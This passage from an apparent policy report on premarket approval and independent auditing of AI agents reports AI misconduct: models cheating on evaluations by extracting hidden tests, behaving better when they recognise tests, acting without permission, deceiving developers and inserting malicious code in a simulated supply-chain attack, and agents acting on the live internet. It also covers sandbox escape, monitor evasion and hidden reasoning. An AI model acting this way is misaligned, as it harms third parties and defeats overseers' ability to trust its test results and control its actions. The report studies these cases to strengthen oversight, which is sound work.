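
With one failure, the sponsor would need about 47,000 tests to support the same claim. The protocol must therefore specify whether the sponsor may extend the series after a failure. If the sponsor could keep testing until the results supported the claim, the risk of error would no longer be 5 percent.

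The tests also have to be independent. If a sponsor rewords each of 300 bug reports 100 times, but the agent responds the same way to every version of a report, the sponsor has only 300 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100. The sponsor also needs more tests if the program that checks the logs misses some failures. If it misses a fifth of them, the sponsor needs 37,500 clean tests instead of 30,000.

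Even if a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is correct, a popular product can still fail many times. An agent that handles a million tasks a month could fail on 100 of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does, and the regulator has to weigh that harm when it decides how much evidence is enough.

### Why the number of attempts matters

An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 still has a 5 percent chance of passing the 30,000 tests. That is a tolerable risk for one version. But a sponsor may have many candidates, because training produces a series of intermediate versions and an engineer can change a prompt in minutes. If it enters 20 unsafe versions and each has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

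1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64 percent.

A sponsor that reports only the successful series would appear to have met the standard.

The calculation assumes that each version's luck is independent, which requires a fresh set of tasks for each attempt. If the tasks were reused, a selection that happened to be easy would help every version. The sponsor could also learn which tasks the agent fails and adjust it until it passes, without making it safer on other tasks. The regulator should therefore keep the tasks secret and replace them after each attempt.

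Much worse versions rarely pass a test of this size. A version with a true rate of 1 in 5,000 has about a 0.25 percent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes is only about 5 percent. If a sponsor ran only 300 tests, both kinds of agent would very likely pass.

A sponsor that finds and fixes the cause of a failure should be able to try again. Instead of banning further attempts, the regulator could require more tests of each version. If each version must pass about 60,000 tests without a failure, the chance that at least one of 20 borderline versions passes falls back to 5 percent. The sponsor would have to declare the number of attempts in advance or accept a higher requirement after each failure.

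### One model, three scores

The scoring rule can matter more than the number of tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) measured the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

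GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a success as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included programs that revealed the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
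|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Excluding the runs in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the middle row. The model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, and behind Claude Mythos by the strict count, but far ahead of both by the generous count.

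METR normally counts cheating as failure, so it had a rule before it saw these results. It still did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and could not fully automate AI research, based on the general trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

Suppose a law required extra containment for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under one rule and covered under the other two. A sponsor that could choose the rule after seeing the results would have a strong incentive to pick the one that exempts its model. The protocol must also specify whether the estimate or the upper end of the interval counts, because under METR's usual rule the estimate is below 24 hours but the upper end is above 24.

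The cautious way to score cheating depends on the claim being tested. If a sponsor wants to prove that its agent repairs software well, cheating should count as failure, because a customer gains nothing from a program that only appears to work. But if a regulator wants to know whether a model is dangerous, that rule may understate the model's abilities, because a model that finds a way into a hidden test suite has shown a skill that could help it break into other systems. METR adds that the wording of the task and the prompt can affect how often a model cheats, so the protocol should specify those in advance too.

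### Limits that more testing can reduce

Bad results are usually easier to interpret than good ones, because a model can pass a test for reasons that have little to do with safety. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, and it did not need 30,000 clean tests to reach that decision. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes a company official as explaining that the model was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

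Test inputs differ from real use. For example, bug reports from well-kept public projects may be clearer than those inside a bank. Testers can reduce this gap by sampling from more organisations and by running the agent on live tasks without putting its repairs into service, similar to the shadow deployment the FDA suggests for medical devices. But the 3/*n* bound applies only to the population the testers sampled, so even a million more tests on public projects would provide little evidence about the bank.

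Developers keep finding failures in real use that their tests had missed. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that a model its employees were using for long tasks had taken misaligned actions (ones its developers did not intend) that earlier evaluations had not revealed. OpenAI replayed a small set of these situations with a new monitoring system, which caught considerably more of the actions and missed only some of low severity. Such replays are worth adding to a protocol because they come from real use, but they cover only failures that someone has already noticed.

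Weak elicitation causes a different error. Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do, with better prompts, tools or further training. Getting a model to write a working attack proves that it can, but testers who fail may just not have found the right method. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers' policies call for evaluations that elicit a model's full capabilities, which is a demanding standard. An earlier post by thezvi, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, argues that no team can bring out everything that the internet will find after release, so developers should set their thresholds with that in mind.

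A regulator should set the pass mark below the level of dangerous ability it considers unacceptable, to allow for methods that the testers missed. If a model becomes unacceptable once it can complete half of a set of attack tasks, the pass mark might be a third, though the size of this margin is partly guesswork. For tests of dangerous ability, the protocol should also set a minimum number of elicitation methods and count the best result, because extra attempts make these tests stricter. In a test of safe behaviour, extra attempts make it easier to pass by luck.

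Attackers adapt to whatever the testers did. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be fine for ordinary users, but an attacker can send automated requests until one works. If each request had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of working, 30,000 requests would give the attacker a 95 percent chance of at least one success. The attacker could then publish the successful wording, which might work nearly every time for others.

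A protocol for adversarial testing should specify the attackers' skills, time, access and tools in advance, rather than a list of attacks. The sponsor could then claim, for example, that ten specialists with full access to the product failed to obtain forbidden attack code in 500 hours. More hours would strengthen that claim but would not extend it to methods that attackers invent later, a limit that also applies to tests of open weights.

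### Limits that remain after many tests

More tests of the same kind do not help if the model recognises them as tests and behaves better than it otherwise would. Suppose the repair agent recognises 90 percent of its 30,000 tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 3,000 show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the clean record is no evidence of how it behaves when it thinks it is not being tested. The sponsor usually does not know what percentage of tests the model recognises, so it cannot correct for this.

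Models' ability to recognise tests is a current problem, though measurements are scarce. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not report how often it occurred. Such reasoning does not prove that a model would behave differently in real use, and part of METR's evidence comes from tests in which the model openly cheated. OpenAI now wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set blocking thresholds for such recognition, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

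Sponsors can make tests more realistic, or check the model's written reasoning, its "chain of thought", for signs that it has recognized the test. That reasoning helps only if it reflects what the model is doing. Developers try to keep it useful by not training on it, because a model penalized for suspicious reasoning may learn to leave such reasoning out while behaving as before.

METR found the visible cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. If future models misbehave much less, METR could become more concerned, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. A regulator could hardly require some misbehaviour for approval, so it would need evidence about how training produced the good behaviour. METR thinks nobody can get this evidence from an ordinary pre-release evaluation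 without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Rare catastrophes are hard to test for. To rule out a rate higher than one catastrophe in 10 million tasks, the sponsor would need about 30 million tests without one. It also cannot let a catastrophe happen, so it has to measure warning signs, such as attempts to leave the sandbox, and guess how often they would lead to disaster. The tests also usually involve one agent at a time, while a catastrophe could involve many. Hundreds of agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, and testing each one separately would not have measured what they did as a group.

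Carpenter and Ezell use two ideas from economics to explain why drugs are easier to test than AI models. Drug reviewers know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have well-developed probability models for them. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Under radical uncertainty, they cannot even list all the possible events. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may involve both.

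More testing can turn some Knightian uncertainty, where the probability of harm is unknown, into ordinary risk that can be estimated, if the harm is frequent enough to appear in tests and conditions stay similar. It helps much less with harms nobody has imagined, because adversarial testing tends to cover scenarios people already have in mind. Bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough shock from falling house prices. A regulator can ask outsiders to propose new scenarios, but it cannot know how many are still missing.

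Carpenter and Ezell also argue that being able to imagine the end of the world does not justify the strictest possible response, and that an assessment of a terrible scenario should include what people would do to stop it. Without a known frequency for such a catastrophe, a regulator cannot simply calculate expected benefit and harm. It can still limit the number of users, the agent's access to other systems or the speed of release, which reduces the damage from failures it has not foreseen.

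### Safety cases

A dossier can present a safety case rather than just a list of test results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as nuclear power have used them for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

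The sponsor starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For the repair agent, the main claim might be that the agent reaches an outside system in fewer than 1 in 10 million tasks. Three smaller claims could support it:

- The agent tries to leave its sandbox in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, according to the prespecified test.
- The sandbox stops at least 99 percent of attempts, according to inspections and to tests in which engineers deliberately attack it.
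- A monitoring program stops at least 90 percent of the attempts that get through the sandbox, according to tests with planted attempts.

If these rates hold in combination, multiplying them gives 1 in 10 million, a claim the sponsor would otherwise have needed 30 million clean tests to support. But the last rate has to hold for the attempts that defeat the sandbox, which are likely to be the cleverest ones. If nine out of ten of them also evade the monitor, the risk is about nine times higher. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly concludes from the Hugging Face attack that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

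Safety cases suit unusual products better than a fixed list of tests, because the sponsor can choose evidence that fits the design and must explain why it supports the claim. They also give the sponsor more freedom to argue towards the answer it wants. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review later found that the people who prepared it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Prespecification helps with this weakness, because the regulator and the sponsor could agree on the requirements and tests before the sponsor makes its argument, as in Salvador's scheme.

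In September 2026 OpenAI proposed something similar for an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company would like the documentation to amount to a safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities bring unexpected complexity. The guidelines have three parts:

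- Technical safeguards include checks that training does not reward cheating, worst-case stress tests, isolated sandboxes, tamper-proof records and live monitoring that can pause a run.
- Operational rules include written dissents, a review of the remaining risks, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.
- Investigations establish the cause of any misaligned behaviour and why the developer did or did not detect it.

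The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use or release of the model. thezvi considers them far better than current practice but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also objects to relying on lists of risks. This criticism is fair, because a safety case can be convincing about every hazard on its list and still omit the one that matters. He would count a misaligned attempt as an incident even when something prevents it, as the scoring rule for the repair agent does.

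By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases internally and required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees and then to release. On 30 November it called for industry-wide limits. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would concern how reliably they can monitor a model. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, to help set common benchmarks. Perplexity could help determine when a new safety case is due, but it would not show whether the safety case's argument is sound.

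All of these reviews leave the decision with the developer. Under premarket approval, the regulator would have to accept the safety case, and someone other than the sponsor would have to check its evidence. OpenAI has started on outside checks by agreeing to let Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, examine whether its models could secretly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi lists the claims Apollo will assess: that training did not encourage such subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Much of the rest depends on the last claim, because seeing no attempts is weak evidence if a model could hide them.

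## What an independent auditor checks, and the access it needs

Apollo's assignment at OpenAI is one of several jobs that people call auditing. An outside body can judge a test plan before testing begins, or verify that the developer ran the tests as planned and reported the results truthfully. It can also repeat tests and add new ones, or examine the developer's safety procedures, such as its rules on who may release a model.

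An auditor has to judge the plan for a sponsor's safety tests, because accurate results from a bad plan prove very little. It also has to verify the results, since a sponsor could follow a good plan and still leave out the failures. The auditor should repeat some of the tests too, because a mistake in how the sponsor set up a test may not show up in the logs. It needs to examine the sponsor's procedures only where they affect the evidence, for instance to find out who could have edited the logs.

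Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "audit" more broadly. They want auditors to verify a frontier developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate the whole organisation, including its information security and internal use of models, against laws, industry practice and its own policies. This scope suits continuing oversight of a frontier developer, but it is more than a regulator needs to decide on one repair agent.

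An auditor tells the regulator how far to trust the evidence. The regulator decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and only the regulator can forbid the sale. The FDA does both jobs itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed separating them for AI. Under his plan, qualified third parties would test models for four kinds of danger, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

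A contracted evaluator has a smaller role than an auditor. It tests the model that the developer supplies, within an agreed scope. Even if its tests are excellent, it usually doesn't know what other tests the developer ran, so it cannot vouch for the whole dossier. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* recounts that METR described its early work for Anthropic and OpenAI as piloting "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures" and said that it did not yet have formal arrangements. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, values outside assessments for confirming safety claims, adding independent methods and supplying expertise, but only "where appropriate", a decision that premarket approval would not leave to the developer.

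### An audit of the software-repair agent

Suppose the repair agent's sponsor is preparing the sandbox test, with a pass mark of no failures in 30,000 tasks. The auditor reviews the protocol before any test that counts. It notices that all the bug reports come from public projects, although the sponsor hopes to sell to banks. The endpoint also covers only what the agent does inside the sandbox, so it would miss a repair that could open a network connection later, when a developer runs the accepted code elsewhere. The sponsor adds private projects and a second endpoint for such repairs. The auditor sends its comments to the regulator, which can see any advice the sponsor rejected.

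Next, the auditor checks the version by recording hashes of the weights, prompt, tools and sandbox settings before the tests and comparing them afterwards. It also has to inspect the servers that will run the commercial product, because the sponsor could test one version and sell another. Developers often test while the model is still changing. When METR's predecessor, ARC, examined GPT-4 for OpenAI, it said that a reliable judgement would require it to experiment on the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

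The auditor then checks the sponsor's scoring against the logs. If the sponsor has scored 1 percent of the runs wrongly, a random sample of 300 logs has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the errors. But a single hidden failure would be enough for the model to miss the pass mark, and the same sample has only a 1 percent chance of including it. The auditor should therefore scan all 30,000 logs with its own program, and read by hand a sample of them and every log that either its program or the sponsor's flagged.

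The auditor also has to look for missing logs. If the servers did enough work for 45,000 tasks and the sponsor reported 30,000, the sponsor must explain the other 15,000. They may be harmless trials from before the protocol, or a complete test series that had bad results.

For the repeated tests, the auditor might run 3,000 tasks, half of them new. Finding no failures would only support a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, which is not enough to confirm the sponsor's claim of 1 in 10,000. But the auditor could still find a large discrepancy, such as five failures on the new tasks. The auditor also plants 200 fake escape attempts in the logs. If the sponsor's scoring program finds only 160 of them, the sponsor needs more tests without failures to support the same claim.

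Some findings will remain unresolved. In this example, 40 runs have incomplete logs, and the protocol counts such runs as failures. The sponsor blames a power cut and wants to exclude them. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. The sponsor may therefore submit the data centre's records, but the auditor should not change the scoring rule. The auditor reports the 40 runs, the evidence of a power cut and the disagreement.

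Finally, the auditor signs an opinion. Financial auditors use four standard kinds. A clean opinion means they found no material problem, and a qualified one means the accounts are sound apart from a stated exception. They give an adverse opinion if the accounts are misleading as a whole, and a disclaimer if they could not get enough evidence. The repair agent's auditor would give a qualified opinion, reporting that the dossier matches the records except for the 40 runs and that the agent missed its pass mark under the written rule. The regulator could refuse approval, order a new series of tests or accept the explanation.

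### What the opinion certifies

The auditor's opinion covers one version, one configuration and one protocol. The auditor certifies that the plan was adequate for the stated claim, that the sponsor followed the plan, and that the dossier matches the records the auditor examined. The auditor does not certify that the agent is safe, that it will do more good than harm, or that it has no dangerous behaviour outside the tests. OpenAI expressed a similar reservation about its own results in a September 2026 addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), noting that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

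An opinion can also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to attach explicit conditions to their findings, so that a finding lapses automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. The auditor's opinion on the repair agent would lapse if the sponsor replaced the base model or connected the sandbox to the internet. Automated monitoring could detect some of these changes between full audits.

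METR (2026) has already given something like an adverse opinion. In May, it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR was judging the argument for the conclusion, so the conclusion could still have been true.

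METR also disclosed that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence, on which Anthropic's report relied heavily. METR had seen some of this evidence through other collaborations. An auditor in an approval system should state such limits on its review in its opinion, where an official will see them.

### Why queries alone are not enough

How much an auditor can find depends on what the sponsor lets it see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The table applies them to the repair agent.

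| Access | What the auditor receives | What it could learn about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black box") | Permission to submit tasks and read the results | How the agent handles the tasks that the auditor thought of |
| Partial internals ("grey box") | Some inner data, such as the probability of each possible next word | How close the agent came to giving a different answer |
| Model internals ("white box") | Weights, internal activity and permission to fine-tune | Whether forbidden abilities return after a little training |
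| Records and staff ("outside the box") | Code, training data, internal test results and explanations from engineers | Whether the sponsor omitted bad results or ignored a known weakness |

An auditor can have access to records without access to weights, or the reverse.

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. A model accepts so many possible inputs that an auditor has to guess which ones to test, and tends to miss unusual failures such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The auditor also cannot study the parts of a system separately, so it may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it.

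With the weights, an auditor can calculate how small changes in the input would affect the output, and use this to search for attacks efficiently. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating strings of text on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. With permission to fine-tune the model, the auditor can also check whether safety training has removed an ability or only hidden it.

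Access to a model's internal activity can sometimes give an auditor evidence that the model lacks a certain behavior. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. An auditor who can only query the model has to look for flattery in its answers. If a classifier with access to the model's internal activity could not distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt to users' politics.

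This is a sound argument for giving auditors more than query access, but the case for weights is weaker than the case for records. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internal activity are imperfect, and that some attacks using only queries compete well with those that use the weights. Auditors need records for verification. In the repair agent's audit, they need server records to search for 15,000 missing runs, and examining the weights could not replace those records.

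*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that queries should be the minimum in any audit. Queries provide concrete evidence about the system being audited, work for any type of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper's position, because a minimum need not be sufficient. A regulator could require queries and test records for every product, and add access to the weights when a model has dangerous abilities or when the sponsor's safety case depends on what happens inside the model.

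### Trade secrets and leaks

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Thieves could steal an auditor's copy of the weights, and a rival could save a lot of money by learning how a company trains its models. Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working inside their offices might take that knowledge to competitors, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Remedies under discussion in October 2026 included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

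Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection:

- Technical: the auditor sends its analysis programs to the developer's servers and receives only the results, or develops them on a mock model before the developer runs them on the real one.
- Physical: the auditor works in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as international nuclear inspectors visit the plants they check.
- Legal: contracts and laws punish leaks and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

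Even with the technical route, some apparently harmless results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so a developer must be able to object to a request, and somebody has to settle the dispute. But developers already accept a comparable risk from their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

Auditors also need to keep some information secret, including the test tasks, because a sponsor that saw them could train its agent on them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that external evaluators use a setting that prevents the storage of content. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which confidential computing kept the evaluator's prompts hidden from the developer. Confidential computing hides data from the owner of the machine that processes it.

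Publication causes harder disputes, because outsiders may need information that a company considers a trade secret to judge a risk. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in an article carried by The Indian Express. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve full texts. An approval regime would ease the problem, since the auditor could send the full report to the regulator and publish a redacted version. The public would still have to rely on the redacted version to judge whether the regulator had decided well.

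Access can also endanger people outside the company. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. AISI disclosed in an incident report that in 10 of those runs, an agent acted without permission against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 recorded actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, carried out the other two. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A permit for hazardous tests should therefore cover auditors and government testers as well as developers.

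### The UK test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's next prominent result shows why an auditor has to report the configuration it tested. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI tested in a simulated security exercise whether the model would attack software outside its assignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, within the simulation, Astra created false identities, deceived developers and inserted malicious code into open-source projects. These were supply-chain attacks, which target a program through the outside software it uses.

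| Model | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

AISI ran these tests with Astra's cyber classifiers, which are supposed to block this kind of activity, turned off. The 29.2 percent figure therefore does not estimate how often the public version would complete an attack. If the classifiers stopped, say, 99 percent of the attacks, the rate in the same exercise would fall to about 0.3 percent, but a regulator cannot tell from AISI's figure how many they would stop.

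The result still matters because safeguards can fail. It shows what the underlying model may attempt if someone gets around the classifiers, steals the weights or uses the model internally without them. A regulator should therefore ask for tests both without the safeguards, to measure what the model tends to do, and with them, to measure what a customer is likely to encounter. The test without safeguards matters more for a model with open weights.

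Other details of the set-up affected the result. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have stopped some of the attacks. AISI also tried clearer instructions that limited the assignment to a list of local systems, but Astra still completed an occasional attack on the simulated internet. Astra may also have noticed that it was in a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results.

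The auditor's description should also include the computing budget. In an earlier AISI test, models tried to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Most of the newer models had 10 runs each, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and AISI found that models got further as the budget increased. An auditor who stopped at a tenth of that budget would have found the models less capable.

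In another AISI test, published in December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had again disabled the safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and said that it had released the model with stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The result is still useful, but a regulator could not apply it to the commercial product without checking the version and testing again.

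### Current outside reviews and their levels of assurance

AISI mostly adds its own tests and does not certify the developers' results. It sometimes works with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to AISI, the two institutes jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024, when both had other names, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements, and by May 2026 it had them with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) notes that CAISI concentrates on security risks and objects that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. That is fair criticism of the arrangement as regulation, but the tests could still be useful evidence for an agency with a veto.

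METR comes closer to verifying what developers claim. METR says that when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Such evidence is useful when a company cooperates, but it would probably not expose a company determined to mislead its reviewer. In March 2026, according to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models.

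The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, has proposed a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
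- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 would reduce the auditors' reliance on unchecked assumptions further, but is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

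These levels measure confidence in the audit, not the safety of the model, so an AAL-2 audit could show quite convincingly that a company's safeguards are poor. If even the best audits today cannot rule out deception, a regulator responsible for premarket approval needs other protections, such as penalties for false statements and its own right to inspect.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to a more permanent arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Outside evaluators would get continuing, "employee-like" access to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He wrote that they could check practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt the approach too, according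 to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They could see roughly what the company's own risk assessment teams see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the withheld information, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports.

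Anthropic is giving evaluators other than METR less access, under a three-tier system it is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, started in that tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR was in the top tier when SecureBio started.

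OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and their assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report a refusal to confirm. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models' internals. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which is the assignment closest to vetting safety tests.

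thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain employees, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. On the terms that OpenAI published, he is right. The company has hired four capable investigators for specific questions, which may produce valuable findings but is not employee-like access.

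Even METR's larger role at Anthropic has practical limits. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Krell points out that large banks have teams of examiners and processes that have been examined for decades. Bank supervisors also work for an authority that can order changes, whereas METR can only report what it finds.

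## What makes an auditor independent

An auditor can be independent in some respects and not in others. For example, METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic chose METR, and METR's team works inside the company at its invitation. A regulator who relied on such a team would have to judge whether these ties could affect its findings.

### The parts of independence

The table divides independence into seven parts and gives an example of how each could go wrong in the repair agent's audit.

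| Part | Question | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who chooses the auditor? | The sponsor asks three auditors how they would score incomplete logs and hires the most lenient |
| Payment | Who pays? | The sponsor cuts the budget when the auditor asks for more tests |
| Terms of pay | Does the fee depend on the result? | The auditor earns a bonus if the agent passes |
| Other business | What else links the auditor to the sponsor? | The auditor helped to design the sandbox, or its staff hope for jobs at the sponsor |
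| Publication | Who decides what others may read? | The sponsor receives the only copy of the report |
| Supervision | Who checks the auditor? | Nobody ever repeats the auditor's work |
| Liability | Who pays for the auditor's mistakes? | The contract protects the auditor from every claim, even for gross negligence |

An auditor paid by the sponsor is more independent if a regulator chooses the auditor and sets the fee. The FDA depends partly on fees from drug companies, but a company that dislikes the FDA's decision can't seek US approval from another agency. A sponsor that chooses its own auditor can hire a different one next time, so even a flat fee gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

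Liability is harder to get right. An auditor that faces no liability may be careless, but a small non-profit could not pay for the damage from a large cyberattack, and unlimited liability might drive it out of the field. Capping liability and requiring insurance would be a reasonable compromise, and would give insurers a reason to examine the auditor's methods.

### The Gujarat experiment

Factories in India provide good evidence of how much these arrangements matter. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed several parts of auditors' independence at once and measured the effects on the auditors' reports and the factories' pollution.

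Since 1996 the state of Gujarat had required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the waste water and the boiler's exhaust, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and allowed them to be decertified for a false report.

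Plants still shopped for lenient auditors. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (nearly $500) per audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently did not take all the measurements they reported.

The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of them, chosen at random, had to follow new rules:

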